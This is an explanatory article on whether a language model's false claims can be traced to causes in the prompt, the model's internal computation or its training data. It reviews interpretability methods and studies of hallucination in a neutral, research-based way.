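# Can a language model's false claim be traced to its causes inside the model?

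## What would count as tracing a false claim to its cause?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one word or piece of a word at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models sometimes make false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes these as confident, plausible falsehoods, and most researchers call them hallucinations. Another name is confabulation, meaning a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact. Some researchers use that word only for answers that vary arbitrarily when someone repeats the question, a usage found in the April 2026 paper *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. The wider sense is better suited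 to searching for causes, because an error that a model repeats word for word needs explaining as much as one that changes.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named the famous AlexNet paper on image recognition, which Karpathy did not help write.

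Tracing that answer would require finding the words in the prompt that triggered it, the steps inside the model that produced it, and the training documents that made the model more likely to give it.

### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how they work. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

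Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which then works on one position at a time. Each head takes a weighted average of the vectors at all positions up to the current one, transforms it and adds the result to the stream. Each neuron in the MLP responds to a particular pattern in the stream and, when active, adds its own vector. Some researchers liken this to a memory that returns a stored value for the right key.

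After the last layer, the model compares the stream at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, the logit, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts over. Since heads and MLP layers only ever add to the stream, the logit of a word $w$ is a sum:

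$$\text{logit}(w) = \Big(x + \sum_k c_k\Big)\cdot u_w$$

Here $x$ is the starting vector of the last token, $c_k$ is what the $k$-th head or MLP layer added, and $u_w$ is the stored vector for $w$. So $c_k\cdot u_w$ measures how much one component directly added to the score for $w$. The equation leaves out a rescaling step, which analysts usually hold fixed. A component can also affect the score indirectly by changing the input to later components, and the sum does not separate out that effect.

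All the stored numbers come from training. Pretraining adjusts them over a huge amount of text so that the model gives high probability to the word that comes next. Kalai and colleagues proved that this alone pushes the model towards writing false statements, even if every document is true. Their argument uses the model to classify statements as valid or invalid, by checking whether it gives each one more than a certain probability. They showed that the share of false statements the model writes is at least about twice the share of statements it misclassifies.

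Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't tell whether a claim about them is true unless it has seen the fact in training. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. This lower bound on errors applies only when the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. Pretraining tends to produce this match, but later training can undo it.

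In that later training, called fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations and on ratings of its answers. Among other things, they try to make it decline when it has no answer. Lindsey and colleagues show the difference with an unfamiliar name. When they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball", but when they asked the question in a chat, it apologised and declined to name a sport.

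The correction is incomplete, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to scoring. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines and makes far fewer errors. If this diagnosis is right, many confabulations are partly caused by how developers choose among models, and searching the training documents will not reveal that cause.

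### Why answer, and why this answer?

In the Karpathy case, we can ask why the model answered instead of declining, and why it named AlexNet rather than another paper.

Lindsey and colleagues were not surprised that the model named AlexNet as a paper by Karpathy, because he works on deep learning, AlexNet is a well-known deep-learning paper, and a model that has begun to answer will produce a plausible guess. They were more interested in why the model didn't decline to answer, which they traced to features that respond to familiar names. (A feature is a direction or unit in the model's internal activity that stands for something a person can name.) If they are right, the familiar name explains why the model answered, but it could equally have led the model to name a paper that Karpathy did write.

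A model's decision to answer can be measured separately. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) uses the logits just before the model writes anything. It subtracts the highest logit among words that open an admission of ignorance, such as "Unsure", from the highest logit among all other words. If this margin is positive, it indicates that the model is about to answer. Across ten models and three sets of questions, the sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. When a question had no available answer, the margin was still positive 27% of the time on average.

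Nguyen and colleagues then searched for the attention heads and MLP layers that move this margin and found a small group in every model, a median of 5.2% of all components. When they amplified the ones that favour abstaining, by factors of up to three, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. So a researcher can influence whether a model answers without first tracing the source of any particular answer. They therefore describe the error as a failure of control, not of knowledge.

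Their study covers only unanswerable questions, though, and the Karpathy question has correct answers. Explaining an error on an answerable question depends more on explaining why the model chose that particular answer, and there may or may not be a satisfying explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the Nature article, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. It makes sense to ask why the model answered at all, but the best explanation for why it said 15 June on one attempt may be that random sampling happened to produce that date.

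### Three places to look

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that separate research communities attribute model outputs to the input, to the training data and to internal components. Their terminology differs more than their methods do. Researchers in all three fields remove something and observe how the output changes, use gradients to estimate the effect of removal, or fit a simple linear model to the results of many removals.

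A real cause in the prompt, the model's computation, or the training data can still leave most of the error unexplained. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined. Karpathy's name therefore made a difference, but the comparison does not show why the two names have different effects. An internal feature for familiar names would explain that, though not how training produced the feature and connected it to answering. Documents that discuss Karpathy alongside deep learning might explain the connection. But the same documents presumably also help the model answer other questions about Karpathy correctly, so they cannot explain the error without the prompt and the computation.

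*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists possible sources of error in pretraining, in post-training and when the model is used. A search of the pretraining text might find the documents that make AlexNet a natural guess but miss the fine-tuning examples that failed to teach the model to decline to answer.

### What a trace has to show

The basic test is counterfactual. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces it to David Hume, who defined a cause as something without which the effect would never have existed, and to the philosopher David Lewis, who made the idea precise. For Lewis, an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. To apply this test to a confabulation, a researcher removes the suspected cause, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the false answer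 disappears or becomes less probable.

Researchers have three main ways of doing this inside a model.

- Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher replaces its output with zeros, with its average over other text, or with its output on an unrelated prompt. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can put the model into a state that it never reaches in normal use, so that the damage shows little about the component's ordinary role.
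- Activation patching copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In their illustration, the model is about to output "Italy". The researcher pastes in one MLP layer's output from a second prompt, and the prediction flips to "France".
- Steering turns a feature up or down. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressed its features for Texas and switched on those for California. The output changed from Austin to Sacramento.

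Activation patching can identify different components as the cause of a behaviour, depending on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two tests. Pasting corrupted activity into a good run tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, while pasting good activity into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. In their example, a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace", the necessity test identifies an attention head, a neuron and the word embeddings, but the sufficiency test identifies only the neuron.

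Tracing a false claim to its cause takes more than correlations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. The lowest level is association. For example, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activity, may predict from one layer whether the model will refuse a request. This shows only that the layer contains that information. The next level is intervention, which shows that changing the layer changes refusals under the conditions tested. The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt.

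Tracing a false claim to its cause requires a counterfactual judgment about what the model would have said if that cause had been different. Joshi and colleagues consider such judgments largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, while Mueller thinks counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because a researcher controls the whole computation. These views conflict less than they seem to, because rerunning the model with one vector altered establishes what that vector contributed on that prompt, but not whether "familiar name" is the right description of it. Testing the effect of a training document in the same way would require training the model again.

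A trace also needs a contrast, because "Why AlexNet?" is incomplete without an alternative to compare it with. Ferrando and colleagues note that an explanation of a single output word mixes together everything that favoured it, including grammar. Subtracting the score of an alternative word $o$ removes whatever favoured both words equally, and the direct contribution of a component becomes $c_k\cdot(u_w-u_o)$. If the alternative is "I", the opening of an apology, the calculation helps explain why the model answered. If the alternative is the first distinctive word in the title of a paper that Karpathy wrote, it helps explain why the model chose AlexNet. The two calculations can easily identify different components.

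A trace can also be incomplete. If ablating a feature lowers the probability of the false answer from 0.9 to 0.7, the feature is a cause, but most of what produced the answer lies elsewhere. A chain of causes can fail the counterfactual test as a whole even when each link passes it. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of the ducking. Yet the boulder did not cause the survival, since the hiker would have lived without it. A trace from a training document to a feature, and from that feature to the false answer, therefore requires a test of the whole path as well as of each step.

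Finally, a good trace should predict the model's behaviour on new prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which an ablation suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the same circuit proved brittle on others. If familiarity with the name caused Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer, it should make the same error about other researchers whose names are familiar to it but whose papers are not. An explanation that fails in those cases might still be true of the original prompt, but it would be of little use in preventing other errors.

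### When removing a cause changes nothing

The counterfactual test can miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same effect on its own. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have shattered even if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw is a cause by this test. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it can make a search for the source of a false claim fail.

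Suppose, purely for illustration, that two web pages in the training data each credit Karpathy with AlexNet, and that either is enough to teach the model the falsehood:

| Pages in the training data | Probability of the false answer |
| --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.90 |
| B only | 0.90 |
| neither | 0.05 |

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in an output when someone retrains the model without that example. For page A it is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0, and for page B it is also 0. A researcher who tested the pages one at a time would conclude that neither caused the claim, although removing both would lower the probability by 0.85.

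One remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a page adds over every order in which the pages could arrive. Page A adds 0.85 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after B, so its value is 0.425. Page B gets the same, and the two values add up to the full 0.85. Zhang and colleagues note that this takes too much computation, because $n$ documents have $2^n$ possible subsets and each needs its own training run. Mueller, writing about components inside the model, recommends searching over sets instead of single items, and inserting a suspected cause where it was absent as well as removing it where it was present. In the example, inserting page A into a training set with neither page reveals its effect, raising the probability from 0.05 to 0.90.

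How often overdetermination occurs in practice is less clear. When Mueller wrote, nobody had shown strict overdetermination among the components of a large language model. More often, the components' effects add up, so each one's effect can be measured. Researchers had documented a related case, preemption, in which a backup attention head takes over when they ablate the main one. Strict overdetermination seems more likely in training data, because web pages often copy one another.

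### Four kinds of error

Which of these tests to try first depends on what went wrong. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, divide confabulations into four kinds. They picture the prompt as calling up one of several associations, or keys, each of which leads to an answer. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

$$P(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{prompt})\,P(y \mid \text{prompt}, k)$$

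An error can enter through either factor: the right key may lead to a bad answer, or the wrong key may win.

When the model lacks the relevant knowledge, even the right key does not settle whether it gives the right or the wrong answer. We should not expect to find a training document that asserts the falsehood. The causes are the gap in the training text and whatever made the model answer anyway. The particular wrong answer may be little more than a random draw from plausible answers, as with the DeepSeek birthdays.

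Wrong knowledge means that the right key is strongly associated with a false answer. The model tends to repeat such an error unchanged every time. A search of the training data is most likely to find the cause of this kind of error, because the model may have learned the falsehood from documents that state it, though it may also have generalised wrongly from true ones.

In distraction by context, the model gives the correct answer once it has the right key, but something in the prompt makes a competing key more probable. The search for a cause naturally starts with the words of the prompt, and Tong and colleagues neutralised single keywords to find the ones responsible. Training is also a background cause, because it set the strength of the competing association.

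In unstable inference, several keys or lines of reasoning are about equally probable, and small chance differences in sampling determine which one the model uses. A trace can therefore be completely accurate for one run and still not fit the next run of the same prompt.

To sort real errors, they tested separately whether the model could supply the relevant knowledge, then ran the original prompt six more times. On two of the four benchmarks, the knowledge test gave a probability for the correct answer. They labeled the error wrong knowledge if this probability was below 0.25, and missing knowledge if it was from 0.25 to 0.75. Above 0.75, the model evidently had the fact, so they classified the error by the repeated runs. Five or six wrong answers counted as distraction, and two to four as instability. They applied similar rules to the other two benchmarks, using counts instead of probabilities.

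| Kind of error | ScientistQA (telling two scientists apart) | TriviaQA (trivia) | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | DROP (reading comprehension) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing knowledge | 43.0% | 37.4% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Wrong knowledge | 5.4% | 47.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Distraction by context | 34.7% | 11.2% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Unstable inference | 15.3% | 2.4% | 20.0% | 9.8% |
| Unclassified | 1.7% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

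The columns are not strictly comparable because the knowledge tests differ between benchmarks. The labels also describe only behaviour, and Tong and colleagues stress that they are "not identified latent causes". For instance, a persistent error on a fact that the model can supply elsewhere looks like distraction, but the sorting does not show which words distracted the model, or whether any did.

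The labels are still easy to assign and useful for deciding where to look first. For the Karpathy error, an investigator would ask the model in a separate conversation whether Karpathy or one of the real authors wrote the AlexNet paper, and repeat the original question six more times. The investigator would start with the prompt and the internal steps if the model reliably picked the real author but kept crediting Karpathy when asked the original question, and with the training data if it confidently picked Karpathy.

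## Which words in the prompt set off the error?

The easiest way to look for a cause is to change the prompt and see whether the false answer goes away. This needs little or no access to the model's internal activity, and none to its training data. It is hard to decide what to change and how much to infer from the result. Deleting a word can leave the prompt ungrammatical, and a change that removes the error from one prompt may not remove it from another.

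### Searching for a trigger

Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for words that trigger the same false answer in many different prompts. In one of their examples, OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, had to complete the name of a successful singer born in New York, starting from "El". It wrote Elton John, who is English, instead of the correct answer, Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made Elton John more likely despite the word "never", presumably because he wrote songs for the film.

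They call any selection of the prompt's tokens a subsequence, provided the tokens keep their order. The tokens need not be adjacent. The association between a subsequence $s$ and a false output $o$ is

$$\Psi(o,s)=\log\frac{P(o\text{ in the output}\mid s\text{ in the prompt})}{P(o\text{ in the output})}$$

If the false answer appears in 2% of outputs overall but in 40% of those where the prompt contains $s$, the ratio is 20 and $\Psi$ is about 3. A value of zero means $s$ makes no difference.

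These probabilities are defined over every prompt that anyone might type, so Sun and colleagues estimate them from 512 random variants of the original prompt. They make the variants by replacing some of its tokens with others that have similar vectors, so "born" might become "died" or "married". They then check which variants still make the model produce the false output. A 20-token prompt has more than a million subsequences, too many to score, so they start with single tokens, keep the best 20, try adding each remaining token to those, keep the best 20 again, and so on.

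Sun and colleagues also tried this on GPT-4o, asking it to summarise a preprint from a link. GPT-4o instead described the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. The search picked out fragments of the link, including the digits for the year and month. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when a similar link came after random tokens or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

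For a larger test, they took 100 prompts from each of seven sets, on topics such as biographies, scientific references and prime numbers. They kept the half of each prompt's tokens that a method ranked most important and filled the gaps in four ways, ranging from random tokens to sentences written by ChatGPT. The score is how often the false string reappeared in the output.

| Method | Llama-70B | OLMo-7B |
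| --- | --- | --- |
| Subsequence search | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| Attention weights | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| Gradient SHAP (based on gradients) | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| LIME (a linear model fitted to altered prompts) | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| ReAgent (based on replacing tokens) | too slow to finish | 23.7%, on five of the seven sets |

Part of this lead comes from the comparison itself. The search selects subsequences by how often the false string returns in altered prompts, and the test measures nearly the same thing, while the other methods score single tokens within the original prompt. Sun and colleagues also chose the prompts whose errors recurred most often, so the results provide little evidence about errors that a model makes only once. Half of a prompt is also a rather large trigger, though they report rates above 20% even when they kept only a quarter.

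A bigger problem is that the test only checks whether a string appears, not whether it is false in the new context. In one case, OLMo-7B had to find references supporting the claim that "AD" means "After Death", and the target string was "Anno Domini". In the altered prompts, the model correctly explained that AD stands for Anno Domini, and this counted as reproducing the error. In another case, Llama-70B had wrongly listed Neptune among the planets with an "l" in their names. One altered prompt didn't ask about any particular letter, and the model listed seven of the eight planets. Neptune was among them, so this also counted as the error. In these cases, the search found a real association between words, but not the cause of a false claim.

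The associations seem to reflect the training text. For each trigger, Sun and colleagues calculated what share of the OLMo-7B pretraining documents containing it also contained the false string. This share correlated with how often the trigger reproduced the string (0.72), although the documents containing both may not be the ones that taught the model the link.

### Neutralising one keyword

Tong and colleagues use questions that offer two candidate answers, so they can measure which answer a word pushes the model toward. One prompt asks whether a musician associated with Warner Bros. Records, but not with an act called the All-Stars, is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer must be Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that "Warner Bros. Records", which fits both men, has a much stronger link to Clapton in the training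 text.

To test such explanations they define a margin between the wrong answer $y_w$ and the right answer $y_r$:

$$m(x)=\ell(y_w\mid x)-\ell(y_r\mid x)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to a name after prompt $x$. A positive margin $m(x)$ means the model favours the wrong answer. They then neutralise a keyword $k$ by replacing its input vectors with the model's average vector, leaving every other word in place. The resulting change in the margin is $u_k=m(x)-m(x\setminus k)$. If $u_k$ is positive, the keyword was pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

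In one question, the right answer was Stephen Hawking, but the model preferred Peter Higgs by a margin of 0.67. In the simplest form of the counterfactual test, removing the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" changed the margin to −0.33, so the model then preferred Hawking.

Tong and colleagues repeated the measurement on ScientistQA with Llama 3.1 8B, using only questions for which separate checks had shown that the model had the relevant facts. The keywords concerned awards, education, fields, occupations and positions. In 454 wrong answers, neutralising a keyword moved the margin by 0.453 on average, which multiplies the relative per-token probability of the two names by about 1.6. Neutralising an unrelated stretch of the same length moved it by 0.037. Education had the largest effect, at 0.648, while occupation's was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

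In 612 right answers, however, the average effect was 0.500, slightly larger than in the wrong ones. (Both figures average effects with their signs, so opposite pushes partly cancel, and a typical keyword may matter more than they suggest.)

A keyword's strong effect isn't enough to conclude that it caused an error, because correct answers also have to depend on something in the prompt. When the model correctly identified the biologist Shinya Yamanaka, the mention of one prize, the Canada Gairdner, was useful evidence, and removing it took the margin from −1.63 to −0.01, almost a tie.

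The model also seems to link keywords to people about as strongly when it answers wrongly as when it answers correctly. Tong and colleagues asked the model to describe each scientist and counted how often it mentioned the keyword. For the questions it got wrong, the keyword appeared in 41% of descriptions of the scientist whose profile supplied it and in 8% of descriptions of the other scientist. For the questions it got right, the figures were 39% and 7%.

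### Keywords that pull in opposite directions

The balance between keywords might distinguish errors from correct answers. Tong and colleagues took up to six cues from each question and neutralised every combination of them, which gives up to 64 versions of one prompt. Two cues compete if they push strongly towards different answers. Competing pairs made up 19.3% of cue pairs when the model answered wrongly and 13.7% when it answered correctly. The difference is statistically clear but modest, and many correct answers also involve competing cues.

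The effects also do not add up. Sun and colleagues derive a formula in which the log-probability of a false output is its base rate plus the associations of all the subsequences in the prompt. The formula holds only if the subsequences are independent, but overlapping pieces of one sentence are not. Tong and colleagues found that almost 30% of the interaction between cues came from combinations of three or more, so testing words one at a time or in pairs can miss part of the explanation.

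Their most convincing evidence comes from 91 errors in which two keywords strongly opposed each other. They generated ten new answers for each version of the prompt.

| Words neutralised | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The keyword favouring the wrong answer | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| Unrelated words of the same length | 38.0% | 60.1% |
| The keyword favouring the right answer | 15.4% | 83.5% |
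| Both keywords | 25.9% | 70.5% |

The misleading keyword was clearly a cause of these errors, since neutralising it helped and neutralising unrelated words didn't. But it was far from the whole cause, because the model still gave the wrong answer 44.7% of the time after the keyword was neutralised. These were also favourable cases, chosen because each had a strong keyword on both sides.

Tong and colleagues built an error detector from the same idea. It finds the most influential phrase, deletes it and remeasures the effects of the remaining phrases. If the original answer was wrong, deleting a misleading phrase should let the correct evidence determine the answer. If it was right, deleting the supporting phrase should leave the model without a clear answer.

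The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 with Llama 3.1 8B on the ScientistQA questions whose facts the model had. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On all of ScientistQA, including questions whose facts the model lacked, the AUROC fell to 0.794.

The detector uses the model's internal activity as well as the keyword changes, so its score of 0.910 does not measure how well keywords explain errors. A version with only the activity from the unaltered prompt scored 0.894. The keyword changes added more for Qwen2.5 7B, raising the score from 0.762 to 0.853, and more still when Tong and colleagues applied detectors trained on scientists to athletes, musicians and buildings. The changes therefore help predict whether an answer is wrong, but a classifier can use them without identifying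 the cause of any particular mistake.

### Where a keyword gets its pull

If associations from training give keywords their influence, changing the training should change that influence. Tong and colleagues tested this with 50 pairs of fictional people. They further trained only the last four layers of three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 40 sentences about each person. Two of these sentences linked the person to one institution, while the number linking that person to a second institution ranged from 2 to 28. For the other person in the pair, the two institutions were swapped.

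The test prompts contained biographies of both people. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it could not help tell the people apart, but it still affected the models. Tong and colleagues compared prompts that mentioned the institution more strongly linked to the wrong person with prompts that mentioned the other institution. The difference in margin was close to zero at equal exposure. At the highest exposure, it was 0.232 for Qwen2.5, 0.064 for Llama 3.2 and 0.564 for Ministral 3. The difference tended to rise with exposure in all nine runs, three for each model.

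Each run started from the same model and only the mix of sentences varied, so this is good evidence that exposure itself causes the shift. However, the size of the shift differs almost ninefold between Llama and Ministral, and a shift in preference does not necessarily change the answer. The experiment also used only a short period of extra training, whereas the associations behind a real error may have built up over trillions of tokens.

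### Knowledge overshadowing

A model can make this kind of mistake even if all its training data was true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The paper calls this knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association displaces a rarer one that fits the prompt better.

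They define it using two groups of true statements that share most of their words. The statements in the larger group lead to one answer, and those in the smaller group, which differ by a distinguishing word or phrase, lead to another. Overshadowing occurs when the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt. They measure its rate as

$$R=\frac{P(\text{common answer}\mid\text{rare prompt})}{P(\text{common answer}\mid\text{common prompt})}$$

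The denominator corrects for how well the model learned the common answer in the first place.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens, which let them control exactly how often each association appeared. The rate of overshadowing rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio between the more common and less common groups of statements, so going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much overshadowing as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The rate was also higher in larger models and when the distinguishing phrase made up less of the prompt. The error can come from the relative frequency of true statements, so someone who searched the training text for a page calling Kim Jong Un a singer might find nothing.

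Overshadowing also complicates the search for triggers. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes deleting one condition from the prompt and checking whether the output probabilities change. If they barely change, the model was making little use of that condition. In the North Korean example, a search for the most influential words would presumably return "North Korea" and miss "singer", even though the error is due at least as much to "singer" having too little influence. Deleting an irrelevant word would also leave the probabilities unchanged, so finding this kind of cause requires knowing which words *should* have affected the answer.

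Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, introduce PhantomCircuit, a framework for following overshadowing through training. Their example is a model that names Beijing as China's most important economic centre. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, on artificial data and measured the rate of overshadowing after each pass through the data. The rate climbed to nearly 100% early on and later fell. They argue that training first reduces the errors on common statements, which make up most of the total error. Once the model has learned those, the rare statements account for more of the remaining error, and training begins to correct them. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* also reports that memorised knowledge overrides a prompt's constraints early in training.

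In these experiments, larger models entered the overshadowed phase sooner but also recovered faster. More data made the phase start earlier and slowed recovery. The model-size result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models overshadow more. The two groups may have measured at different times, since Zhang and colleagues compared models at the end of training.

Huang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by comparing a model's activity on two prompts that differ only in the distinguishing word. They estimated how much each connection between components affects the choice between the two answers, then kept the strongest connections. Attention heads that focus on the distinguishing word disappeared from this group as overshadowing began and reappeared as it faded. This is consistent with an overshadowed model making too little use of that word, although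 a head's attention to a word does not by itself show what the head contributes to the answer.

To find the overshadowed word automatically, Huang and colleagues delete each word in turn and choose the one whose deletion most raises the probabilities of the answers the model was already considering. This finds a word that lowers the probabilities of those answers, but not enough to rule them out, rather than a word with no effect.

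### The name as a trigger

The name is the obvious trigger in the Karpathy question, and replacing it with a neutral one would almost certainly change the answer. But the name could matter because it makes the model more likely to attempt an answer or because it makes AlexNet a likely answer, and replacing the name changes both at once.

Tong and colleagues' margin can't separate them either, because it compares two given names and leaves out the option of admitting ignorance. A margin between answering and declining, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, would measure how much the name affects that choice. It would not identify what inside the model makes a familiar name have a different effect from an unfamiliar one.

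## Did the model recognise the name it was asked about?

If Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the question about Karpathy because his name was familiar, its internal activity should differ between familiar and unfamiliar names before it starts to answer. Researchers have looked for this difference mainly in small open models, where they can read and change every vector in the residual stream. Their main tools are probes and sparse autoencoders.

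### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To build a probe, which is a small classifier, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, labels each by whether the answer was wrong, for example, and saves the residual-stream vector $h$ from one layer and token position. Training then finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for the formula

$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

so that $p$ is close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A probe of this kind is just a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, and it leaves the model unchanged.

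A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites the vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is:

$$a=\text{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}})$$

In words, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the stream for each feature, adds a constant, and keeps the result only if it exceeds that feature's threshold. Otherwise the feature's activity is zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

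$$\hat{x}=aW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activity and adds the results. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_0$, which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty for each active feature. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at a time. People name the features afterwards from the text that activates them, and the names can be wrong.

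### Familiar names in Gemma 2

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for entity recognition, an internal signal of whether the model has facts about a named entity. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers.

The researchers first tested which names the model knew. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

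Next they recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. The separation score of a feature $j$ for unknown names is

$$s_j=f_j^{\text{unknown}}-f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the fraction of names on which the feature is active. A feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. Swapping the two terms gives the score for known names. The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked near layer 9 and then levelled off.

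Ferrando and colleagues wanted features that worked for every kind of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs. They also excluded features that were often active on ordinary text. The top feature for known names responded to Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". All the words in "20 Angry Men" are common, so this feature can't just be detecting rare words.

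The separation is imperfect. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested both features on 800 names that had not been used to select them. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known-name feature and 0.745 for the unknown-name feature.

### Changing the signal

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model, which Google had fine-tuned to decline some questions. They added a multiple of the feature's direction to the stream:

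$$x\leftarrow x+\alpha d_j$$

The researchers turned up the unknown-name feature at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's question. The model then declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. For comparison, the researchers also added random features with the same strength.

Turning up the known-name feature could have the opposite effect. The model normally declined a question about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but with the feature turned up it invented an answer. This is the more relevant result for the Karpathy error, where familiarity is the suspected reason the model answered. It is also the weaker one, because the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly across the whole set of questions.

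In a third test, the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. They found this direction with autoencoders trained on the base model, before any chat fine-tuning, so they suggest that fine-tuning used a signal that already existed. The steering effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

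Attention heads in later layers copy facts about a person or film from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. The study also found that two of these heads, in layers 18 and 20, attended less to unfamiliar names. Turning up the unknown-name feature made them attend less even to familiar names, and turning up the known-name feature had the opposite effect. Recognition may therefore affect how much stored information reaches the answer, as well as whether the model declines to answer.

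### Recognising a name is not knowing the fact

A model can recognise Karpathy without having learned which papers he wrote, and the recognition feature may have the same value whether or not it has learned them. In a sentence such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the name comes before the words that specify the fact. Information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones, so the feature's value at the end of the name is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the director or the release date.

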